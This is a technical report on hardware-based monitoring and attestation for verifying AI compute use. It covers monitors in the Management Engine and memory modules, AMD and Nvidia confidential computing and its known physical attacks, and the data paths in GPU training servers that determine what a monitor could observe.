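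Checking the 4 KB table of system calls took about half a second. Fetching the data took 0.26 seconds, sending the result over the network took 0.22 seconds, and the comparison took 7 milliseconds. Monitoring usually reduced the machine's memory bandwidth by less than 0.3%, and by 0.98% in the worst test. The system detected the five real rootkits that the researchers tried, as well as changes they made by hand to the kernel and to hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines.

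But the Engine was slow. It executed about 15 million instructions per second, against billions for the main processor, and had less than 3 MB of memory to spare. It took 21 seconds to read a list of under 3 KB that was scattered around memory. The system reliably caught malicious changes that lasted more than 0.7 seconds, but the detection rate fell steadily as their duration dropped below 0.4 seconds. Sending 64 KB of memory to another computer took 4.9 seconds, so a full copy of the test machine's 2 GB would have taken about 45 hours. Intel's newer Engines execute roughly 400 million instructions per second by the paper's figures, but the researchers did not test one.

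Their test machine was old even in 2019. It had a Core 2 processor on an Intel DQ35JO motherboard, which means that the memory controller was still in the northbridge, together with the Engine. The overhead figures therefore describe the layout before the move. In later layouts the Engine is somewhere else:

| Machine | Where the Management Engine is | How it reaches main memory |
|---|---|---|
| Core 2 with a Q35 chipset | Northbridge | Through the controller on the same chip |
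| Intel desktops since 2009 | Platform controller hub on the motherboard | Over DMI and through the processor's controller |
| Many later Intel laptops | Hub die in the processor package | Over a link inside the package and through the processor's controller |

The Engine lost its place beside the memory controller and now had to reach memory through the processor, as other devices did. It survived because Intel wanted to keep it. Intel designed the old northbridge, the new hub and the processor, so it could move the Engine and give it a new route to memory. Nvidia did not control Intel's designs and permanently lost its place beside the memory. A monitor that depends on its position in another company's design can therefore disappear in a redesign unless that company wants to keep it.

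A monitor that survives in this way loses some independence. Zhou and colleagues had no source code for the Engine, so they had to reverse-engineer its firmware and insert their own code using a method from earlier security research. They suggest that developers could work with vendors instead, and a regulator would presumably have to. Other researchers have found security flaws in the Engine, and some have tried to disable it because it has so much power and outsiders have so little control over it. Using the Engine also doesn't entirely avoid the routing problem. An IOMMU can block it from most of main memory, and it cannot read the processor's registers by itself, so the researchers had to add code that runs on the main processor to get one important register value.

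### A monitor in the memory module

Liu and colleagues put their monitor, MGuard, in the memory module so that it would not depend on the chipset or the processor. MGuard uses FB-DIMM, a type of server memory in which each module has a buffer chip and the modules form a chain. The memory controller communicates only with the first buffer, which passes commands and data along. All the traffic on that memory channel therefore goes through one chip outside the processor.

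MGuard adds a small processor, 256 MB of private memory and some filtering circuits to the first buffer chip in the chain. It works like this:

1. The buffer passes each command or piece of data on as usual and puts a copy in a queue, so the original does not have to wait.
2. A filter discards idle signals and compares the bank and row of each remaining command with a table of memory pages to track. The table can have about 16,000 entries.
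3. If the page is on the list, the circuits note whether the machine read or changed it, and can save the data in the private memory.
4. The small processor wakes up periodically, checks the hashes of the tracked pages and reports problems over its own cable.

MGuard can record every write to a tracked page that reaches memory, so unlike Copilot, it does not depend on taking a snapshot at the right moment. It can keep up because looking up a page takes 1.9 nanoseconds, while commands arrive at least 2.5 nanoseconds apart. Its workload is also light because it tracks the kernel, which accounted for an average of 4.3% of memory accesses in the ten benchmark programs. A monitor that recorded all the data in a training run would have a far heavier workload.

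The researchers tested MGuard in simulation and did not build the chip. It caught all the hypervisor rootkits and 11 of 12 kernel rootkits, missing one that altered data in a part of the kernel that its software did not check. The additions would make the buffer chip 9.1% larger and would not slow memory down. The paper's figures for the average increase in the whole module's power use are inconsistent, at 4.4% in the results and 3.5% in the conclusion.

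Like HMTT, MGuard misses data that stays in the processor's caches without reaching the module. Liu and colleagues suggest making the processor empty its caches periodically, which would require some support from the processor. The monitor also needs the controller's mapping of addresses to banks and rows to identify which part of the kernel a command refers to. A server with several memory channels would need a modified module on each. Liu and colleagues did not try to protect against an owner with physical access, who could replace the module.

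The memory module is one of the better positions for independent checking, though, because modules follow public standards and companies that do not make processors can supply them. One of the researchers worked at Samsung, a large memory manufacturer. A regulator could in principle order such modules from a company other than the processor's designer and compare their reports with the processor's own counters.

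MGuard was designed for the buffer chip in FB-DIMM memory modules, which Intel had used in Xeon servers that still had a front-side bus. Intel switched to ordinary DDR3 when it moved the memory controller onto the processor, so by the time MGuard appeared in 2013, Intel's mainstream servers no longer had that chip. Liu and colleagues thought the idea would also work with DDR4 but left this for future work. Even where a suitable buffer exists, a monitor in the module can check the contents of memory only if the processor sends them unencrypted.

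## Memory encryption and attestation at the on-die controller

Many server processors can now encrypt everything they send to the memory modules, and moving the memory controller onto the die made this much easier. All memory traffic now goes through one circuit just before it leaves the silicon, and the processor's designer can put an encryption engine there. When the controller was in the northbridge, encrypting data there would have left them readable on the front-side bus. If the processor had encrypted data before the bus, any disk controller or graphics card that read memory by DMA would have received encrypted data.

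AMD described its first version of memory encryption in 2016. It used one key for the whole machine. It protected against stolen memory modules and probes on the wires, but any software with access to memory could still read everything. Later versions give each virtual machine its own key, so a customer can run a virtual machine on a cloud company's server without the company being able to read the virtual machine's memory. This is called confidential computing, and the protected virtual machine is a trusted execution environment. AMD's current version is SEV-SNP, and Intel has a similar one called TDX.

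### One protected write and read

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's design, starting with the hardware. Suppose a program in a protected virtual machine changes a 64-byte cache line and later reads it back.

1. When the virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the same die generates a random key K for it. It loads the key into the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot use.
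2. The program writes the line, which stays readable in the caches. Encrypting at every cache access would be far too slow.
3. When the line leaves the caches for memory, it carries a number that identifies the virtual machine. The controller uses the number to select K and encrypts the line in four blocks of 16 bytes.
4. The ciphertext crosses the motherboard to the memory module, which stores it like any other data.
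5. When the program reads the line again, the controller fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it with the same key and puts the readable line back in the caches.

The encryption also depends on where the data are stored. For a block P at address a, the controller computes a value T from the address and then the ciphertext C:

C = E(K, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here E is the standard cipher AES, and ⊕ flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. To decrypt, the controller computes P = D(K, C ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where D reverses E. Identical blocks at different addresses therefore have different ciphertexts, and a block copied to another address decrypts to nonsense.

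*YAVIN* (Fang, Tegge and colleagues, 2026) points out that encryption of this kind hides data but does not detect tampering. AMD therefore added a table that records, for each 4 KB page of memory, the virtual machine that owns it and the address where it should appear. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses a private page. If the hypervisor has swapped the page for another, the virtual machine gets an error instead of the wrong data.

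Requests from devices carry no virtual machine's number, so the controller has no key for them. The virtual machine therefore copies anything meant for a disk or a network card into shared pages, usually after encrypting it in software. If a device requests a private page, the IOMMU checks the same table and blocks the request. Newer AMD processors can make an exception for a device that the virtual machine has authenticated. A monitoring card could in principle be such a device, but the prover's software would have to accept it.

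### What outside monitors lose

Encryption affects the monitors of the previous section very unevenly.

| Monitor | What it can read on an unprotected machine | What it can read of a protected virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card, such as Copilot | Any memory that the IOMMU allows | Shared pages only |
| Monitor in the memory module, such as MGuard | The contents of memory and the time of each write | Ciphertext and the time of each write |
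| Tracing board in a memory slot, such as HMTT | Addresses, and whether each access was a read or a write | The same |

Memory encryption does not affect HMTT, because a memory module needs the bank, row and column in readable form to find the data. A monitor on the memory wires could still measure how much traffic a processor generates, which is useful for reporting usage. MGuard's method of comparing pages with known hashes no longer works, because even approved software has unpredictable ciphertext when it is encrypted under a random key.

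Accelerators in confidential mode block monitors too. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read HBM by DMA, so *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers plugging a monitor into a spare PCIe slot, but it notes that Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks such reads. Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), adds that the full confidential mode switches off the GPU's performance counters. It also restricts the server's management controller, a small computer for remote maintenance, to basic data on the card's health. Nvidia switches off the counters because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing, which is the information a regulator would want from them.

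An operator can choose whether to use these modes, so a developer could adopt them for good commercial reasons and incidentally hide its work from its cloud provider. A regulator that relied on cloud providers to report on their customers' activity would then learn less, but it could ask for a signed report from inside the protected area, which an ordinary server cannot supply.

### How a remote party checks the software

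On an AMD server, attestation goes roughly as follows.

1. AMD puts a unique secret into each chip at manufacture. The security processor derives a signing key from this secret and the versions of its firmware, so the same chip has a different key after a firmware update. AMD issues a certificate for each key.
2. As the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's first pages, the security processor measures them. It keeps a running hash, called the digest, and updates it for each page.
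3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the prover cannot answer with an old report. Software in the virtual machine passes the number to the security processor.
4. The security processor puts the number, the final digest, the firmware versions and various security settings in a report of about 1 KB, and signs it.
5. The verifier gets the chip's certificate from AMD and checks that it leads back to AMD's root key, of which the verifier should already have a copy. It then checks the signature and compares the digest with the one it expects.

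The measurement in step 2 is a chain of hashes. If H is the hash function SHA-384, the digest after page n is

Dₙ = H(Dₙ₋₁, H(pageₙ), address, type, permissions)

Changing one byte of one page changes the final digest, and so does loading the same pages in a different order. The verifier must be able to rebuild the approved software exactly to know which digest to expect. If the compiler leaves a timestamp in the program, the rebuilt copy will have a different digest even though the source code is the same.

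The report also has 64 bytes that the software can fill freely, enough for the random number or for a hash of a longer document. For governance, an approved monitoring program could run in the virtual machine, keep a log of training steps, and put a hash of the log and the random number in those bytes. The verifier would then know which program had been loaded to write the log and that nobody had changed the log since, which a probe on a motherboard could not show.

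*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar idea called workload certificates. The prover declares whether each job is training or inference (running a finished model) and which memory locations will hold the weights and the training data. The hardware certifies the record, and inspectors can later examine the logged data inside a protected environment or on a cluster that both sides trust.

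Few outsiders can use anything like this today. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon both sell protected virtual machines or similar facilities, but neither offers attested inference through its main AI model service. Ansari considers Nvidia's version the most relevant to governance because it covers the accelerator itself, but says attestation of AI workloads still needs research and development.

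### The memory modules are still outside

Attestation reports are only as good as the protection of the keys and software behind them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes work disclosed in 2025 showing that someone with physical access to the connection between a processor and its memory modules can defeat the current protections of Intel and AMD servers and, in some cases, forge attestation reports. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that its products are not meant to withstand such attacks, and AMD took the same position.

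That position makes sense for the cloud. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but relies on the company not to attack its own hardware. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company can probably accept this. In AI governance, the owner of the hardware may be the prover, who has the machine, plenty of time and possibly a strong motive to attack it.

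Sakurai traces the problem to ciphertext that depends only on the key, the address and the data, so a program that writes the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times. The most direct remedy is encryption that varies with every write, for instance by including a counter that goes up each time. The processor then has to store and protect a counter for each piece of memory, which takes space and time. Intel once sold consumer processors with this kind of encryption and discontinued it partly because it was slow. Changing the encryption engine also requires new chips, and Sakurai does not consider it realistic to wait for them as of 2026.

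Fang and colleagues propose changing the memory as well. In their design, the processor and the memory chips agree on a shared key, and the encryption between them also detects tampering. The memory can decrypt data internally and compute on them. If such memory became common, a monitor in the module could perhaps read the contents again. But the design is for small devices outside data centres, and it slowed language models that use 8-bit numbers by 34% compared with unencrypted computation.

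A quicker remedy is to keep the machines where nobody can tamper with them, such as a guarded data centre, but it is difficult to prove that a machine is there. Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of chip, but *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it gives no evidence of where the chip is. An operator could rent a respectable data centre but produce the attestation reports on a machine in a basement.

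In Sakurai's solution, the organisation that runs the data centre signs a certificate for each processor's unique number. The verifier checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the attestation report. This took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. The organisation can cancel a certificate when it sells a server. AMD and Intel have their own forms of endorsement, AMD's mainly for cloud companies and Intel's for owners generally. Rezabek and colleagues have the cloud company certify a separate security chip on the server.

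All these endorsements depend on an honest operator. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible when an AI developer rents chips from a large cloud company and a domestic regulator wants to check the developer. But when the developer owns the data centre, or a government runs it, the organisation under suspicion signs the certificate. The guards would then have to answer to somebody else, or the hardware would need a case that shows inspectors whether anyone has opened it, which Petrie and Aarne propose.

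Reports can also be forged without physical access. Asad and colleagues mention that researchers exploited firmware flaws to extract the root secret from AMD's first SEV-SNP chips. A report forged with that secret can list any firmware version, so a verifier could not exclude forgeries by requiring the latest update. It would probably have to reject that whole generation of chips.

### HBM and Nvidia's confidential computing

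HBM is much less exposed than ordinary memory modules because it has no socket and its connections to the accelerator run inside the package. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes opening the package to probe these connections as technically difficult and very likely to ruin the chip.

Nvidia appears to rely on this instead of encrypting HBM. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the HBM in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its Blackwell generation as holding unencrypted data behind access controls, because encryption would slow every memory access too much. Tinfoil (2026), a company that works with these systems, gives the same account. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) instead states that Blackwell encrypts HBM. The later accounts are probably right, since the 2025 paper was written without access to a Blackwell machine in confidential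 mode. According to its release notes, Nvidia does encrypt traffic to the memory of one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, but that memory is outside the GPU's package.

Data reach HBM through the server's processor. A protected virtual machine encrypts the data and puts them in shared memory pages, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. From Blackwell on, Nvidia also encrypts the links between GPUs. A verifier checks the GPU's attestation report together with the processor's, and the GPU releases the session keys only once the chain of signatures proves valid. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this for Intel processors.

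In Nvidia's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur set three goals: the server's owner should not be able to read the customer's code and data, the owner should not be able to alter them, and probes on the PCIe link or on ordinary memory should not expose them. The goals do not cover "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service, so an operator can always switch the machine off.

The third goal does not hold up well after the 2025 findings. Nvidia leaves protecting ordinary memory to Intel's and AMD's processors, and both companies exclude the kind of attack in question. Gu and colleagues had already warned that anyone who breaks into the processor's protected virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because that virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the data first. SecurityWeek reported that the 2025 work broke Nvidia's GPU attestation this way. Placing HBM inside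 the package therefore helps less than it might, because a verifier who relies on the accelerator must also trust a processor with exposed memory modules.

NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* presents a third generation of the system for its Rubin chips, with one protected area that covers a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The company claims up to 98% of the speed of unprotected machines. On 21 October 2026 it launched Confidential Bare Metal, as reported in Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). This lets AI developers run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres without trusting those companies. The developer operates and verifies the environment itself, so the cloud company can see much less of what its customer is doing. A regulator that wants this information will increasingly have to ask the developer for attestation reports.

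Nvidia is careful about what its protection amounts to. The product page warns that it "does not certify a workload by itself".

### What a valid report leaves open

If nobody has broken the hardware, a valid report shows that a genuine chip with specific firmware started specific software. Asad and colleagues emphasise that the digest identifies the software but does not guarantee how it behaves. The report will look the same even if the approved program has a flaw that an operator can exploit after launch.

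The digest also leaves out whatever the virtual machine loads after starting, including files from disk and code from the network. In AI training, this would usually include the dataset and any earlier weights. An approved training program could hash these files and add the results to its log, but only if it is written to do so. Even then, a verifier could use the hash to judge whether a dataset breaks the rules only if they already know the file.

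For a compute limit, the bigger gap is work that produces no report. A developer with 20,000 H100s could run approved software on half of them and send valid reports for all of those chips, while using the other half to train an undeclared model past the EU's threshold in less than a month. It could also use the same chips for approved work one month and undeclared work the next, unless the verifier required reports covering the whole period.

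According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), an auditor may learn very little from a single GPU's trusted report, because large training runs use so many GPUs. Rack-sized protected areas could help, since 10,000 GPUs fit in about 139 of Nvidia's racks. Each report would still cover only one rack, however, and the abstract of an Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026) still listed among the challenges attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

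*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared computing as a separate problem that needs its own checks. It also warns that a prover could build a cluster that mixes compliant chips with chips that lack the reporting system. The compliant chips would correctly report their part of a job, and the verifier would never learn about the rest.

One partial answer is a registry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes recording each chip's public key alongside its owner, and mentions chips that can run only in protected mode. With a complete registry, a verifier could list the chips that had sent no report, but could not tell whether they were in storage, switched off or training a model. That would require evidence from another source, such as an inspection, the network or the power supply.

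## The paths data take in an AI server

The northbridge carried so much of a PC's traffic because the processor did most of the computing and kept its data in main memory. In an AI server, the accelerators do most of the computing, and each has its own memory and memory controllers. The server's ordinary processor, called the host processor, mainly prepares work for them. A monitor at the host's memory controller would therefore miss nearly all the traffic of a typical training run, whether that controller was on the motherboard or the processor die.

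### Graphics chips had their own controllers first

Data-centre GPUs descend from graphics chips, which had memory controllers years before AMD's change of 2003, so AI accelerators did not get this layout from AMD. The block diagram in Microprocessor Report's *Nvidia Launches Multimedia Accelerator* shows a memory controller in the NV1, Nvidia's first chip, from 1995. It connected the chip to 1 to 4 MB of picture memory. The controller in ATI's Rage 128 had an 8 KB cache for colour and depth values, which reduced traffic to memory, according to Microprocessor Report's *ATI Takes 3D Lead With Rage 128* (1998). In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce3 had four independent 32-bit controllers on the die, whereas its predecessor had a single 128-bit connection (AnandTech's *Lightspeed Memory Architecture*).

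The 2003 change is therefore a precedent for the design of AI chips, not its cause. Both came from pressure for faster memory. On its *Lightspeed Memory Architecture* page, NVIDIA described bandwidth as a critical limit on graphics performance, and a controller on the die helped the chip use that bandwidth well.

Even in 2002, the northbridge was a poor place to observe a graphics card. The GeForce3's own memory could deliver about 7.4 GB/s, while the graphics port on the 845 northbridge carried 1.06 GB/s. With both at full speed, only about an eighth of the card's traffic would have crossed the northbridge. The northbridge was an excellent place to observe main memory, but AI training moved to graphics cards.

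The H100 has the same basic layout on a much larger scale. Its die has ten memory controllers, each 512 bits wide, which serve five stacks of HBM in the same package (NVIDIA 2022).

### One training step

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 3 billion parameters on 1,152 H100s, in 144 servers of eight GPUs each. Each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on its own 4,096 tokens. By the 6 · P · D formula, each GPU does 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, which takes about 0.15 seconds at 50% utilisation. The example uses a small model because the paths are easier to follow. Large models have to be split across GPUs, which generally adds traffic between them.

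The GPU stores three kinds of data for each parameter:

- the weight itself, in 2 bytes
- its gradient, which indicates how the weight should change, in 2 bytes
- a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the training algorithm uses, in 12 bytes.

This comes to 48 GB and fits in the H100's 80 GB of HBM. A step then goes as follows.

1. The host processor sends the GPU its tokens, about 16 KB, over PCIe. It also sends the commands that start the GPU's programs.
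2. In the forward pass, the GPU reads 6 GB of weights from HBM into its arithmetic units and computes the model's predictions. The largest cache on the die holds only 50 MB, so most of the weights cannot stay there between passes.
3. In the backward pass, it reads the weights again, works out how each one contributed to the error, and writes 6 GB of gradients to HBM.
4. The eight GPUs in the server add up their gradients over NVLink, Nvidia's link between accelerators. The data go through switch chips that belong to the NVLink network.
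5. The servers add up their totals over the data-centre network. Each GPU's NIC fetches the data from HBM by DMA.
6. The GPU reads the summed gradients and the 36 GB of precise weights and averages, updates them, and writes back 36 GB plus 6 GB of new weights.

The HBM traffic in steps 2, 3 and 6 adds up to 102 GB. This is a minimum, because it leaves out the intermediate results of the calculation and the reads and writes needed for communication.

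The traffic in steps 4 and 5 depends on how the GPUs are grouped. Let G be the size of the gradients, n the number of GPUs that share an NVLink network, and m the number of such groups. In a common method, each GPU sends

NVLink: 2 · G · (n − 1) / n

Network: 2 · (G / n) · (m − 1) / m

The factor of 2 arises because the GPUs first add up the gradients and then distribute the result. Each GPU handles only 1/n of the gradients in communication between groups, so the network carries much less data than NVLink. With G = 6 GB, n = 8 and m = 144, each GPU sends 10.5 GB over NVLink and about 1.5 GB over the network, and receives the same amounts.

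| What moves | Amount per GPU and step | Path | Does the host processor handle the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 16 KB | Main memory, PCIe, HBM | Usually |
| Weights, gradients and averages | At least 102 GB | HBM and GPU die | No |
| Gradients within the server | 10.5 GB each way | NVLink and its switches | No |
| Gradients between servers | 1.5 GB each way | HBM, PCIe, NIC, network | No, though they may cross its PCIe circuits |

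Of these 126 GB, a monitor at the host's memory controller could record 16 KB, or roughly one byte in eight million.

The host does handle the model itself when developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which they can restart after a failure. In this example, one GPU could send the 36 GB of precise weights and averages over PCIe, usually into main memory and then to disk. The PCIe transfer takes a little over half a second, and the developer might save a checkpoint once an hour. A checkpoint contains far more useful information for a verifier than hours of ordinary host traffic, but the developer's software controls when it is made and where it is sent.

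The commands in step 1 are also small but informative. They identify which programs the GPU is to run and in what order, which would be hard to get from a probe on the HBM wires. So the share of bytes that pass a point is a good measure of how much traffic a monitor there would cover, but not of how informative that traffic is.

### How a network card reads GPU memory

Data going from a GPU to the network used to pass through main memory. The GPU copied the data there and the NIC then read them, so the host's memory controller carried every byte twice. In the early 2010s Nvidia introduced GPUDirect RDMA, which let the data bypass main memory.

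At the start of a job, software on the host reserves a region of GPU memory and gives the NIC the region's addresses. When a gradient is ready, the NIC receives a command with an address and a length. It sends read requests over PCIe to the GPU, whose own memory controllers fetch the data from HBM. The NIC divides the data into packets and sends them to the NIC at the other end, which writes the data directly into the other GPU's memory, so neither server's main memory holds a copy.

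RDMA and GPUDirect RDMA are easy to confuse. RDMA is a protocol that lets one computer read or write another's memory without involving either operating system. GPUDirect RDMA is a direct path between a NIC and a GPU in the same server, and it also works without the RDMA protocol, as NVIDIA explains in an article for developers.

NVIDIA claims a tenfold improvement in performance from bypassing the host's processor and memory. According to NVIDIA's *MLNX_OFED GPUDirect RDMA*, the network feature removes the processor from all network communication between GPUs. At first the processor still had to give the NIC its commands, but a newer NVIDIA library lets a program on the GPU do that. A related feature, GPUDirect Storage, lets disks exchange data directly with GPU memory, so training data and checkpoints can skip main memory too.

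This is perhaps the closest parallel in AI servers to the loss of the northbridge. Traffic that once passed through a shared, observable part of the machine now takes a private route, a change designers made for speed. However, the change was mostly in software and firmware, so a developer can undo it on a given machine. On an H100 in confidential mode, which stops outside devices from reading HBM, data for the network must again go through main memory, and the GPU encrypts them first.

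Data can bypass the processor's software and memory but still pass through its silicon. Many AI servers have a PCIe switch on the board that connects each GPU to a nearby NIC, so the data need not enter the processor. In other servers, the GPU and the NIC plug into the processor's PCIe lanes. NVIDIA tested its library on two Dell servers in which the H100 and the NIC were attached to different processors, so the data probably passed through both. A circuit in those processors could have counted the bytes, but a program running on them would have detected very little of the traffic.

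### What share of the traffic each position carries

The links' peak speeds roughly indicate how much data a monitor at each place could record, whatever AI model is running. The H100 can move about 3,000 GB/s to and from HBM, 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe. The NVLink and PCIe figures count both directions, so PCIe carries 64 GB/s each way. HBM is 3.3 times as fast as NVLink and 23 times as fast as PCIe.

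| Position of the monitor | Peak rate of an H100 | Share if every link runs at full speed | Share in the training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the GPU die and HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 74% | 81% |
| On NVLink | 900 GB/s | 22% | 17% |
| On the GPU's PCIe link | 128 GB/s | 3% | 2% |

The last row includes traffic to both the NIC and the host, since both use the GPU's PCIe link. The example fits the peak rates fairly well, as expected, since Nvidia designs the links around this kind of work. The shares would differ for other work. A model split across GPUs would use NVLink more, and a program that fits in a single GPU could run for days without using NVLink or the network.

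These shares double-count some data, because a gradient on its way to another server also crosses the HBM connection. A monitor on the HBM connection would therefore record nearly everything, including what leaves the chip. But it would have to keep up with 3,000 GB/s, whereas the HMTT board, which recorded ordinary memory traffic, could send out 1 GB/s. Petrie and Aarne point out that a monitor on the data path faces stricter speed and delay requirements the closer it is to the accelerator die.

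### The machines of 2026

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is now in full production. Nvidia sells it mainly in racks of 72, with its own Vera processors as hosts. The published speeds vary. The higher Rubin figures below come from *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, an article by Aubrey, one of Nvidia's technical marketing directors, and the lower ones come from Nvidia's current specification page.

| Peak rate per GPU | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin at launch | Rubin now |
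|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| HBM divided by NVLink | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

The lower HBM figure probably reflects a supply problem. Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s in 2025 and then asked memory makers for much faster chips, partly to catch up with AMD's MI450. In February, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) reported in *Vera Rubin* that the makers were struggling to meet this target and expected the first shipments to reach about 20 TB/s. Because designers compete this hard on HBM speed, a regulator would find it hard to persuade them to accept a monitor that slowed the connection.

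Traffic inside the package has grown faster than traffic on the links that leave it, so a monitor on NVLink would now cover a smaller share of the total than on an H100. The network's share may have fallen further, because an H100 server usually connects eight GPUs by NVLink and a Rubin rack connects 72. If the developer in the example moved the same job to 16 of these racks, each GPU would send 11.8 GB over NVLink and 0.16 GB over the network, about a tenth of the earlier 1.5 GB.

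Engineers have good reason to continue in this direction. *Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing* (Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scientific computing, calls communication between machines arguably the weakest link in many applications. If they do continue, a monitor at the network would still record that the racks were working together, but it would have much less data to work out what they were doing.

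NVLink's switches can also do some of the adding. The H100 generation already had this feature, and Aubrey says it can cut the traffic for summing gradients by up to half. A counter on the GPUs would not count the small part of the training arithmetic that the switches do.

### The host processor gets some traffic back

On PCIe machines the trend was to keep the host processor out of the way. Nvidia's newer systems have partly reversed it. They connect GPUs to an Nvidia processor with NVLink-C2C, a fast link between chips, and the route to the NIC has changed with almost every generation. Chu and colleagues describe three of them:

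| System | Route from GPU to NIC |
|---|---|
| GB200 (Blackwell) | NVLink-C2C to the Grace processor, then PCIe |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | PCIe directly |
| Vera Rubin | NVLink-C2C to the Vera processor, then PCIe |

Nvidia made the last change because the GPU's PCIe interface has too little bandwidth for its NICs. Each Rubin GPU has two 800-gigabit-per-second NICs, which together can move 400 GB/s, counting both directions. Aubrey puts the GPU's own PCIe interface at 256 GB/s. Nvidia therefore sends the data through Vera, whose link to its two GPUs carries 1.8 TB/s.

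A counter in the host processor could record the GPUs' network traffic in a GB200, would miss it in a GB300, and could record it again in a Vera Rubin system. Integration therefore does not steadily move everything out of a monitor's reach. But a rule that relied on this traffic passing through the host processor would have failed within one product generation, for reasons unrelated to governance.

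The fast link also lets GPUs use the host's memory. On Grace Hopper, which pairs a Grace processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, programs on either chip can read and write the other's memory directly (NVIDIA). A developer could keep the 36 GB of precise weights and averages from the example in the host's memory and have the GPU fetch and return them at every step. Over an H100's PCIe link, these transfers would take about 0.56 seconds, nearly four times as long as the arithmetic. Grace's memory can deliver up to 546 GB/s, according to NVIDIA, so on Grace Hopper the same transfers would take about 0.13 seconds and could mostly overlap with the arithmetic.

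In that case the host's memory controller would carry 72 GB per step instead of 16 KB. So training traffic does reach the host's controller when the developer finds this convenient. A developer with something to hide could keep the data in HBM instead, but would then fit less in each GPU.

### Accelerators with I/O dies

AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, has its HBM controllers on separate dies from those that do the arithmetic. AMD stacks eight compute dies on four I/O dies, which contain the HBM controllers, a 256 MB cache, and the links to the host and to other accelerators. A read that misses the compute die's caches goes down to an I/O die, across to a neighbouring I/O die if the data are in a different stack, and out to HBM. The MI350 series of 2025 keeps this arrangement but has two larger I/O dies instead of four.

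This layout is close to that of the 845 northbridge, which also connected the computing chip to memory, a second fast device and everything slower. A circuit in the I/O dies could count memory traffic, traffic between accelerators and traffic to the host without changing the design of the compute dies. But AMD designs both kinds of die, and the I/O dies are underneath the compute dies in a sealed package, so an outsider would have no better access to the memory controller than on an H100.

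Nvidia divided Rubin differently. Chu and colleagues describe two large compute dies, with separate chiplets, or small dies, for NVLink and for the link to the processor. The HBM controllers apparently remain on the compute dies, so a monitor in the NVLink chiplet would have good coverage of traffic between accelerators but none of HBM traffic. In the Vera processor, Nvidia instead moved the memory controllers to chiplets, as AMD had done with Zen 2. Aubrey emphasises that Vera's cores share a single die, which is consistent with this because the controllers can be on other dies.

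Hanindhito and colleagues expect chiplets to flourish because they make hardware cheaper to design. If they are right, the memory controller's position will probably vary between products, so a regulator would do better to specify what a monitor must measure than which die it must be on.

### Custom HBM and the base die

Each HBM stack has a base die under its layers of memory. In standard HBM, the base die contains the circuits that connect the stack to the accelerator, along with some for testing. The controller on the accelerator, not the base die, decides which row or column to read. A public standard defines the connection between the stack and the accelerator, so an accelerator company can buy stacks from several memory makers.

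The connection is very wide. An HBM4 stack, the type in Rubin, has 2,048 data wires, twice as many as its predecessor. Eight stacks have 16,384 wires, which at 10.8 billion transfers per second each give the 22 TB/s that Nvidia announced. The memory bus of the 2002 PC had 64 data wires, all of them on the motherboard.

So many wires take up a lot of room on the accelerator, and chip designers want to recover that space. Marvell, which designs chips for cloud companies, is working with the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix on a version of HBM with a narrower, customised connection. In *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*, Marvell claims up to 25% more area for computing, 33% more memory and 70% less power for the memory interface, though it has a product to sell. Marvell says that the interfaces and controllers will be smaller, but does not say which die the controllers will be on.

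The two main options are to keep the controller on the accelerator, with only a simpler connection to the stack, or to move it into the base die. If it moved, the accelerator would send plain read and write requests to the base die, much as the Pentium 4 sent them to the northbridge. Moving it is practical because base dies are becoming more like ordinary processors. In 2024, for example, SK hynix arranged for TSMC, which makes most AI accelerators, to make its HBM4 base dies.

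| Layout | Die with the HBM controller | Who controls its design |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and, apparently, Rubin | GPU die | Nvidia |
| MI300X | I/O die | AMD |
| Custom HBM, first option | Accelerator die | The accelerator's designer |
| Custom HBM, second option | Base die of each stack | The memory maker, the accelerator's designer or a firm such as Marvell |

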